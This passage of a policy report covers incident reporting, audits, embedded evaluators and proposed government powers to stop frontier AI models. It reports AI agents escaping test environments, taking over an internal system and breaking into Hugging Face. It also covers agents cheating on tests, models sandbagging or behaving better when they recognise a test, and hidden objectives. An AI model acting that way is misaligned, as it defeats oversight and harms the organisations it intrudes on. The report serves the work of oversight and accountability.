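A report might not have informed the public either. California keeps individual reports out of its public records and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to give details, but it means voters and customers must rely on announcements like OpenAI's.

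### Faster notice and a longer list

House Democratic committee leaders have requested that Congress be told of safety incidents within 48 hours. Under that deadline, Congress should have heard about the 5 July takeover by 7 July, the day OpenAI resumed its cyber tests, if the takeover counted as a safety incident. But this is only a request, and a committee is poorly suited to receive these notices because it can hold a hearing but cannot order a company to stop a test. A technical agency could judge notices faster and pass serious ones to Congress.

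Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed a better definition. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the events that developers would have to report promptly:

- loss of control over autonomous agents
- dangerous cyber capabilities
- failures of critical safeguards
- unsafe recursive self-improvement

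A developer would have to report an incident even if no one had been injured. The Hugging Face, Medicare and Anthropic cases would all count as loss of control, and the 5 July takeover could count as a failed safeguard. The duty's weakness is that it covers only "material" incidents, and companies would decide what that means unless a regulator defined it.

Like the FRONTIER Act, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require incident reports, but its main purpose is to let the government shut down dangerous models, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A bill by Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, would instead help people report AI flaws voluntarily.

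Supporters of compulsory reports don't trust the companies to choose what to reveal. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* describes a letter from ten representatives, including Obernolte and Trahan, who objected to "self-selected public reporting". After Anthropic's disclosure, Trahan said "We can’t run AI safety on the honor system", according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*.

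### Learning from near misses

Aviation has a separate system for near misses. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes names and publishes the lessons. NASA does not regulate airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration does, and it generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

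A similar scheme for AI could collect cases that developers now have little reason to share, such as an agent that escaped its test environment but did not access anyone else's systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log every incident and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers, to find out how training produced the behaviour.

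Confidentiality would be harder to keep than in aviation, however, because there are many thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier developers. A detailed report could often identify the company even if it left out the name. The receiving body would have to publish patterns across several cases, or wait until the details were no longer sensitive. Any waiver of penalties should also cover only incidents within the developer's own systems. If an agent enters another organisation's systems, that organisation has a claim to be told, and the developer should not be able to use confidential reporting to keep the break-in secret.

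### Employees who speak up

Staff are often the first to see an incident, and they may report it when their managers won't. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel.

SB 53's whistleblower protection has some of the same gaps as its reporting duty. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A researcher who saw an agent enter a stranger's account in May might not be sure it qualified. An engineer without a risk-management role who noticed the same thing would have to rely on more general employment law. New York's RAISE Act adds no whistleblower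 protection. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has now won a seat in Congress, wants federal protection for AI whistleblowers.

A stronger rule would protect any worker, including contractors, who reports an escape or a concealed incident to the designated authority in good faith. Companies reasonably want to keep trade secrets and details of unrepaired flaws confidential, and protecting reports to the authority but not publication online would address most of that concern. Disputes could still arise if an employee goes public after the authority does nothing.

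### Too many reports, leaked secrets and lawsuits

An authority could receive too many trivial reports. Agents often try to cheat on tests, and OpenAI searched millions of records of their work after the attack. If companies had to report every attempt, officials could miss the important ones. Sorting incidents by severity would prevent much of this. A break-in at another organisation could require notice to the authority and the victim within two or three days. An escape that stayed inside the company could go into the near-miss system, and failed attempts could be reported as totals every few months. OpenAI is already developing severity levels for such behaviour, so it could hardly argue that sorting is impractical.

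Reports can also help attackers if they describe a flaw that nobody has fixed. That justifies keeping technical details confidential for a while, but gives companies little reason to say nothing at all. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident in outline while repairs were still under way. An authority could let a company delay publishing details until the repair was ready, up to a fixed deadline so that a slow repair could not keep them secret indefinitely. The authority would also need good security, since it would hold a list of weaknesses at every major developer.

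The hardest objection to answer is that a company that reports an incident may be giving evidence to people who want to sue it. California sued OpenAI over its escaped agents, and the National Law Review advises developers to catalogue their incidents but also to review which records the law lets them keep private. OpenAI's outside security experts were working for its lawyers, which can shield findings from opponents in court. Congress could bar plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence, so that companies would lose little by reporting. Victims could still sue and prove the same facts from logs and witnesses.

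OpenAI now supports mandatory incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. In the same article, Josh Hawley, the Republican senator investigating the company, complains that it "redacted many important details" about the attack. Neither position settles who decides what a report must contain, and a company that supports reporting in principle can still defeat its purpose if it makes that decision itself.

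## Who can check what a developer says?

Outsiders depend less on a developer's own reports if they can examine the evidence behind them. The evidence they need depends on the claim they are checking.

| Claim | How outsiders check it | Access they need |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | Give it dangerous tasks, such as writing working attack code | A connection to several versions of the model, including one without safeguards |
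| Whether its safeguards work | Try to get past them | The ability to switch filters on and off, and ordinary accounts that get no special treatment |
| Whether the company is secure | Try to break in, and inspect how it stores model weights | Internal systems and sometimes buildings |
| Whether managers follow their own policy | Compare decisions with the published framework | Meeting notes, decision logs and interviews with staff |

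A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, and sometimes how well its safeguards work. A third-party audit also examines the company and reports its findings against a stated standard.

A model can do well in an evaluation while the company that built it remains dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this can happen. The company may use a riskier version internally, with wider permissions than the public product has. It may loosen a filter after the test. Or it may protect its public service but leave its weights exposed to theft.

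Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, stands to gain work from the closer access it recommends. But the break-in mostly involved a model that OpenAI had not released, which supports Apollo's argument.

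### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage leads the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes audits of frontier developers. He and his colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how sure the auditor is of its conclusions, rather than how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

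| Level | Time and access | What a good result would mean | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, some internal information | No glaring problem in that system | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal safety documents, samples of training logs, staff interviews | The company followed its own process in the areas examined | Problems outside the samples; deliberate concealment | $1 million or more |
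| AAL-3 | Years; full access to all models, authority to examine anything | No major hidden training run or serious safety gap is likely | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company is complying, even if it had wanted to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

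The first two levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, can reveal mistakes and carelessness but probably not fraud. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model being audited is the one customers use. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to verify their promises to each other.

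In January 2026 only AAL-1 had been tried. The paper's main example is METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in early and late 2027 if investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

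These dates and costs are loose estimates, and several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that could be paid for audits. Still, several million dollars a year is little for a company that earns billions, and access and skilled staff are harder to obtain than money.

### Governments and private evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. It publishes more about its methods and findings than other governments' testers do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has much less money. Government testers can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, and they don't rely on developers for income. But they find it hard to hire and keep experts, and both bodies can test unreleased models only if developers cooperate.

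Private evaluation groups are small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. Other groups specialise, such as SecureBio, which focuses on biological risks. Perhaps a few hundred people evaluate frontier models full-time, including those at government institutes. Most outside evaluators get no more access than an ordinary customer.

METR had much better access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating developer let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning. The developers also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their work was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. METR assessed whole companies and intends to repeat the assessments at intervals, so their timing does not depend on product launches. However,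 the participants decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

Capability evaluations give results that look more precise. Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI arranged outside tests of its hacking, deception and ability to work alone for long periods. For the last of these, METR gave the model tasks that it had timed skilled people doing. It estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take such people about 137 minutes, with a plausible range from roughly one hour to four and a half. In January 2026 METR revised its set of tasks, and its estimate for the same model rose to 214 minutes. A law that used such a score as a threshold would therefore need to specify the test as well as the number.

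An auditor's access to a model can matter more than the choice of test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. Four teams are too few to prove much, but the result is consistent with the argument that auditors should have more access than customers.

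### The promise to embed evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring in embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both said that evaluators should control what they publish, but negotiations soon stalled over this. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that on 5 October both companies still wanted strict control over publications, fearing that evaluators might take secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not describe all its talks, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. The fear is reasonable, but the details a rival would want can also be the ones that reveal a model's risks.

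Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture would not meet that standard because of the joint business group.

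Anthropic's second arrangement is stronger. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR staff were getting employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot block their reports, but it can ask METR to remove a few categories of information, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR can tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Only METR has this status so far. Evaluators with the least access, such as SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

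Anthropic compared METR's role to that of inspectors who work permanently inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners. He said six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, but that he would still rather have them than nobody.

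OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which divides the work among four organisations.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their training or controls, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
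| Goodfire | Analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. ITPro reports that the evaluators can see some of OpenAI's source code, training data and monitoring systems, but only what each task requires.

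Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that this work has no standards yet, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of partners but argues that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge.

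He is right about the pledge, since an employee would normally be able to talk to colleagues. A narrow task has the advantage that six people can finish it, but the next serious problem may lie outside the four tasks. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what Apollo could not check.

METR's access at Anthropic looks like the kind that Brundage's AAL-2 requires, though to reach that level METR would also have to verify Anthropic's claims directly. OpenAI's pilots go deeper than most earlier evaluations in a few places, but they are not an audit of the company. Both developers can end these arrangements when the agreements expire.

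### What the audit laws require

Illinois is the first American state to require audits. The requirement, in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). These companies must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers. The audit covers compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks, according to WSGR Data Advisor. A company that promises little can therefore pass, as with the White House Accord.

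The auditor must be independent and suitably experienced, and the developer must provide all the necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost at least about $1 million, so a company that refused an audit might pay no more for a first violation than the audit would have cost.

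California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up, by 2028, a way for auditors to become "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show that they have the skills and methods to assess AI risks, and the agency must have procedures for suspending organizations over conflicts of interest, poor work or weak cybersecurity. The organizations may accept payment at normal market rates from the companies they assess, if the payment does not depend on the result.

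A developer gets only a modest legal benefit from such an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A court can count the audit in the developer's favour and still find the developer liable. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an early version that went further and might have protected developers from liability for certified models. Dropping that protection gave developers less reason to volunteer for audits, but it also removed their reason to look for the most lenient auditor.

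From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts the AI audits it covers to join a public state register. Auditors must sign their reports and avoid interests that would impair their independence, and members of the public can report misconduct. The legislature weakened one safeguard. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, while the final version bars them from seeking one only during the audit.

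| Law | Must developers hire an auditor? | Who approves auditors? | Legal benefit for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer hires one that meets the law's conditions | Compliance with equivalent federal rules may count |
| California SB 813 | No | The Government Operations Agency designates those with proven expertise | A court may take the audit into account |
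| California AB 1405 | No | The same agency keeps a compulsory register from 2029 | None in the official summary |

According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of AB 1405 premature because auditors had no agreed standards, so a register could make poor audits look credible. SB 813 partly addresses this, because the agency must identify criteria a year before the register becomes compulsory. But a company consulting the register would still need to know which auditors also had the state's designation.

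The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to get independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators, so developers have an excuse to skip them while qualified evaluators remain scarce.

### Regulatory markets

California's designated organisations resemble an older idea. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI, most recently in a 2023 paper of that name. Their scheme works roughly like this:

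1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods would achieve this outcome.
3. Every developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one.
4. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods.
5. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

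Competition should encourage private regulators to hire experts and update their methods faster than a government agency could. It could also reward the most lenient regulator, so the scheme depends on the government's willingness to withdraw licences.

No state has adopted the whole scheme. Illinois requires developers to buy audits, while California approves some of the auditors. Neither state has set a target for limiting accidents, and auditors in both states check compliance with rules but do not write them. Some federal proposals would combine licensing with mandatory audits, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

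### Who should pay the auditor?

The energy company Enron is an example of what can go wrong when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. In 2000 its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing it and another $27 million from other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress then restricted the other work that accountants may do for audit clients, required lead auditors to rotate and created a board to inspect audit firms. Companies still pay their auditors, and Brundage and colleagues note that conflicts of interest have continued. Accenture's position at Anthropic is somewhat similar to Andersen's, since it is both evaluator and business partner.

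A simple calculation shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If a critical report would mean a 50% chance of losing the contract, honesty costs the auditor

0.5 × 5 × $1 million = $2.5 million

If there is a 10% chance that someone exposes a falsely favourable report, the penalty would have to be more than $25 million for honesty to be more profitable. An auditor also can't easily spread its risk across clients, because there are so few frontier developers. Rules in other industries treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. An auditor with six equal clients would exceed both thresholds, since each would provide almost 17% of its fees.

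If the state assigned auditors and paid them from a pool that all developers funded, auditors would not lose income by writing a critical report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this approach on auditors who measured pollution from industrial plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each one helped. Pollution readings are also much easier to recheck than judgements about an AI company.

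Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a single way to pay for audits, but they want progress in research on the alternatives by the end of 2026. Insurers could also pay, since they lose money when an audit misses a risk that leads to harm they cover. A levy would be cheap: if six developers each needed a $5 million audit every year, the total would be $30 million, or 0.03% of a combined revenue of $100 billion.

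Pooling creates a new dependence, because a government that chooses the auditors can favour lenient ones or use them to punish a company it dislikes. Choosing auditors at random from a list of qualified firms would limit both risks.

### Too few auditors

Illinois' audits start in 2028, so there was about a year and a half to train auditors when the legislature passed the bill, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Accounting firms have plenty of staff who can check records and interview managers, but few who can tell whether a test for dangerous capabilities was any good. One solution is for a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole report and hire specialists for parts of it.

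Many of those specialists have worked for a frontier developer or own shares in one. Excluding all of them might leave too few qualified people. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but let others on the team take part if they disclose their holdings.

The shortage also makes rotation harder. A new auditor is less likely to share the old one's blind spots or friendships, but needs months to learn how the developer works, and the developer's systems can change a great deal in that time. One compromise, used in accounting rules, is to keep the same organisation for several years but replace the person in charge more often. This works only if the organisation has more than one person who can lead an audit.

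### When a model recognises a test

Even a skilled and independent auditor can get a misleading result if the model behaves better during tests. According to Apollo Research, its earlier work with OpenAI showed that awareness of being tested affects how models behave. A model may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which evaluators call sandbagging.

Suppose an auditor gives a model 300 separate chances to break out of a test environment and it never does. The auditor can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, because a model that broke out 1% of the time would pass all 300 tests with a probability of only

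0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Now suppose the model recognises 270 of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30 measure its normal behaviour, so the auditor can rule out misbehaviour rates above roughly 10% but not lower ones. Making the tests harder to recognise would help more than running more of the same kind.

Auditors can build tests from records of real work, read the model's reasoning and look for signs of deception in its internal workings. They can also study what the model did when the company's own staff used it. This requires much more access than an ordinary customer gets, which is the best technical argument for embedded evaluators. But a model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that affects its behaviour, and tools for examining its internal workings are still immature.

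Regulatory markets face this difficulty too. The government is supposed to judge private regulators by outcomes, but the worst outcomes are so rare that a bad regulator could go years without one. If officials rely on test scores instead, regulators may compete to produce good scores. Officials could get better evidence by giving each regulator a model with a known hidden flaw, as in the 2025 experiment, and licensing only the regulators that find it.

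## Should a government be able to stop a model?

Auditors can find that a model is dangerous, but they cannot switch it off. The EU's AI Office can restrict a model on the European market or remove it. California's and New York's frontier AI laws give no one this power, and the United States has no federal law on frontier models. In 2026, members of Congress and Anthropic proposed several ways for the US government to stop a model. The proposals differ mainly in when the government could act: after an incident, when a catastrophe is close, before a release, or before anyone builds the model.

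### A duty to keep an off switch

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would intervene at the latest stage. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Developers would have to keep the technical means to stop their systems, under rules that the Department of Homeland Security would write within 90 days. They would also have to report covered incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

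An off switch is fairly simple if a model runs only on its developer's servers. Even an agent inside someone else's network relies on the model for each decision, so it stops when the developer shuts the model off. The shutdown won't stop an agent that has copied the model's weights to another computer. A sudden shutdown can also do harm if hospitals or banks depend on the model, which is a good reason to allow a slowdown instead.

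The bill has large gaps. It applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If each new model counts as a separate system, a model would be exempt in its first year on the market. The bill also excludes systems a company does not offer to others, and incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that kill switches could win very large majorities from both parties.

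### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would give the government much more information before it had to decide anything. Larger developers would have more duties, and each tier in this table also carries the duties of the tiers above it. The dollar figures are three-year totals.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
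| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire a compliance auditor every year; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Hire a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The bill's list of critical safety incidents resembles California's, but the bill counts a loss of control even if nobody is hurt. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, this would cover any model that breaks out of its test environment. That is the natural reading, but the bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that it kept control as long as it could switch the model off. On the natural reading, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' takeover of an internal system by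 8 July, three days before they attacked Hugging Face.

Under the bill, the yearly auditor examines whether a developer follows its own framework, while the licensed verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. A very large developer therefore could not pass by promising little, as it could under the Illinois law. The verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first.

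The verifier's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and this could allow a great deal of danger. Suppose a model should bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

The model passes easily, even if the people who would suffer in the disaster get few of the benefits.

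A developer must tell the verifier within 14 days what it will do about any faults. The bill sets no fine for rejecting the verifier's advice, though officials could write rules on when a correction is compulsory. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked for powers to make companies close such gaps "early, rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The bill also makes verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so only the risk of losing their licences would keep them careful.

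Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Employees could use the bill's confidential channel for reporting safety incidents, which is open to any member of the public, but the bill would not protect them from dismissal.

### Watching AI build AI

According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's November revision would set disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Officials cannot decide whether to halt such work if they don't know how far it has gone. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a similar duty that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in October.

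A gentler bill from August would let federal testers ask developers how much work their AI completes without human review. Federal tests before release would also have to measure whether a model can do AI research by itself. Developers could still decline to take part in the tests, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*.

Nobody has agreed on what to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned in June that metrics for recursive self-improvement did not yet exist and would have to be built as part of an effort lasting several years. A single percentage could mislead. A company where AI chooses the experiments and people check every line of code may be closer to losing control of its research than one where AI writes 90% of the code but people choose every experiment, even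 though the first company's AI writes less code. A useful disclosure would cover how much of the work AI does, who sets the goals, and who can stop the work.

### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The US House of Representatives text sets out the procedure:

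1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
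3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Either side can appeal.

An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Anyone who wilfully violates it could face up to ten years in prison.

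As in California's law, the threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must be foreseeable and "material", and all the harm must come from a single incident. Ten break-ins costing $200 million each would not reach the threshold, even though they would do $2 billion in damage in total.

The financial case for an order depends on the size of the danger. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about

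(45 ÷ 365) × $50 billion ≈ $6.2 billion

during the 45 days of a provisional order. If the order stopped all its sales, the lost revenue would be about six times the damage in the smallest disaster the bill covers. Against a $1 trillion disaster, the same order would be worthwhile if it had even a 0.6% chance of preventing it. Lost revenue is only a rough measure of the cost to society, and the calculation leaves out deaths. Still, it is a good reason to use the bill's narrower options, such as blocking one feature or requiring a particular safeguard, whenever these would be enough.

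### Asking a judge first

Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if disaster was foreseeable and imminent. As in the FRONTIER Act, the disaster would have to cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act has a longer list of risks, which also includes chemical and nuclear weapons.

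Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to issue the order, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. This protects against a reckless or partisan official better than letting the department issue the order itself. The drawback is that the model could keep running while lawyers argued, although American courts can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency. Judges also have no special knowledge of AI and would depend heavily on each side's experts.

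Anthropic's draft would let the government stop a model, a power that the White House Accord does not mention, even though Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its own models hard to stop. The draft would also require outside evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger within 72 hours, so the department would not depend on the developer to report it.

### Licences since 2023

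In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. Two months later, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made the argument more fully in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They identified three problems with waiting until after a model's release to act: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model can fail, and the model can spread beyond anyone's control. They recommended safety standards, registration and reporting, and discussed requiring licences to release models or even to train them.

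Altman later turned against requiring government approval before release, telling senators in May 2025 that it would be disastrous. He may have sincerely changed his mind about how well a government could handle approvals, but by then OpenAI also had a much larger business that a delay could hurt.

Congress has repeatedly considered weaker versions of this power. The Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would bar anyone from releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations without taking part in an Energy Department testing programme. Violators would be fined $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier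 AI* reports that the tests would look for loss of control, use as a weapon and "scheming behavior". The bill is weaker than a licensing requirement because developers would have to take part in the tests, but their models would not have to pass.

The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to register by filing a statement of who owns it and paying a fee if it wants to build or run a frontier model, but officials similarly have no general power to turn it away. Maria Cantwell's framework, as Crowell & Moring describe it, concentrates on incident reports. Those reports could support a later decision to stop a model, but they do not create a power to do so.

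A bank-style charter would go further by licensing the company instead of each model. American banks need a charter to open, and they are supervised continuously by examiners who can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice before anyone loses money. An AI charter could require secure test environments, off switches that work and enough staff to monitor agents. It would suit developers that change their models every few weeks, since they would not need a new approval for each version. But it would require a large body of examiners, which no government yet has.

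### Bans

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would forbid the release of superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include an AI's ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission, and keep operating when a person tries to shut it down.

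The effect of the ban depends on how many criteria a model must meet. AI already speeds up research, and OpenAI's agents have entered secured systems. If either were enough to trigger the ban, it would cover models already in use. If a model had to meet every criterion, a developer could escape the ban by showing that the model's off switch worked. That might be sensible if someone independent tested the switch.

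Representative Ro Khanna plans a narrower ban, according to news reports cited by Crowell & Moring. His Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. Employees who released unauthorised systems or disabled safeguards could face criminal penalties. Opponents can argue that both bans would give up large benefits, perhaps including new medicines, to prevent a danger that may not appear. Supporters can answer that the power to intervene later would not help if a model had already become impossible to stop.

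This table compares the proposals on the points that decide how easily a government could use them.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Standard of proof | Appeal | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident | Homeland Security | No special standard reported | Normal court review of agency orders, unless the bill limits it | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Preliminary determination, then "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Hearing, then court after a final order | Covered |
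| Anthropic's draft | Near-term risk above $1 billion or 50 casualties | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Enough to persuade the judge | Normal appeal from a court order | "Use" covered, without saying whose |
| S. 2938 | Release without taking part in tests | Energy Department | Proof that the developer did not take part | Normal court review | Rule applies at release |
| Development licence or charter | Failure to meet the conditions | Licensing agency | Set by the licensing law | Usually a hearing, then court | Could be covered |
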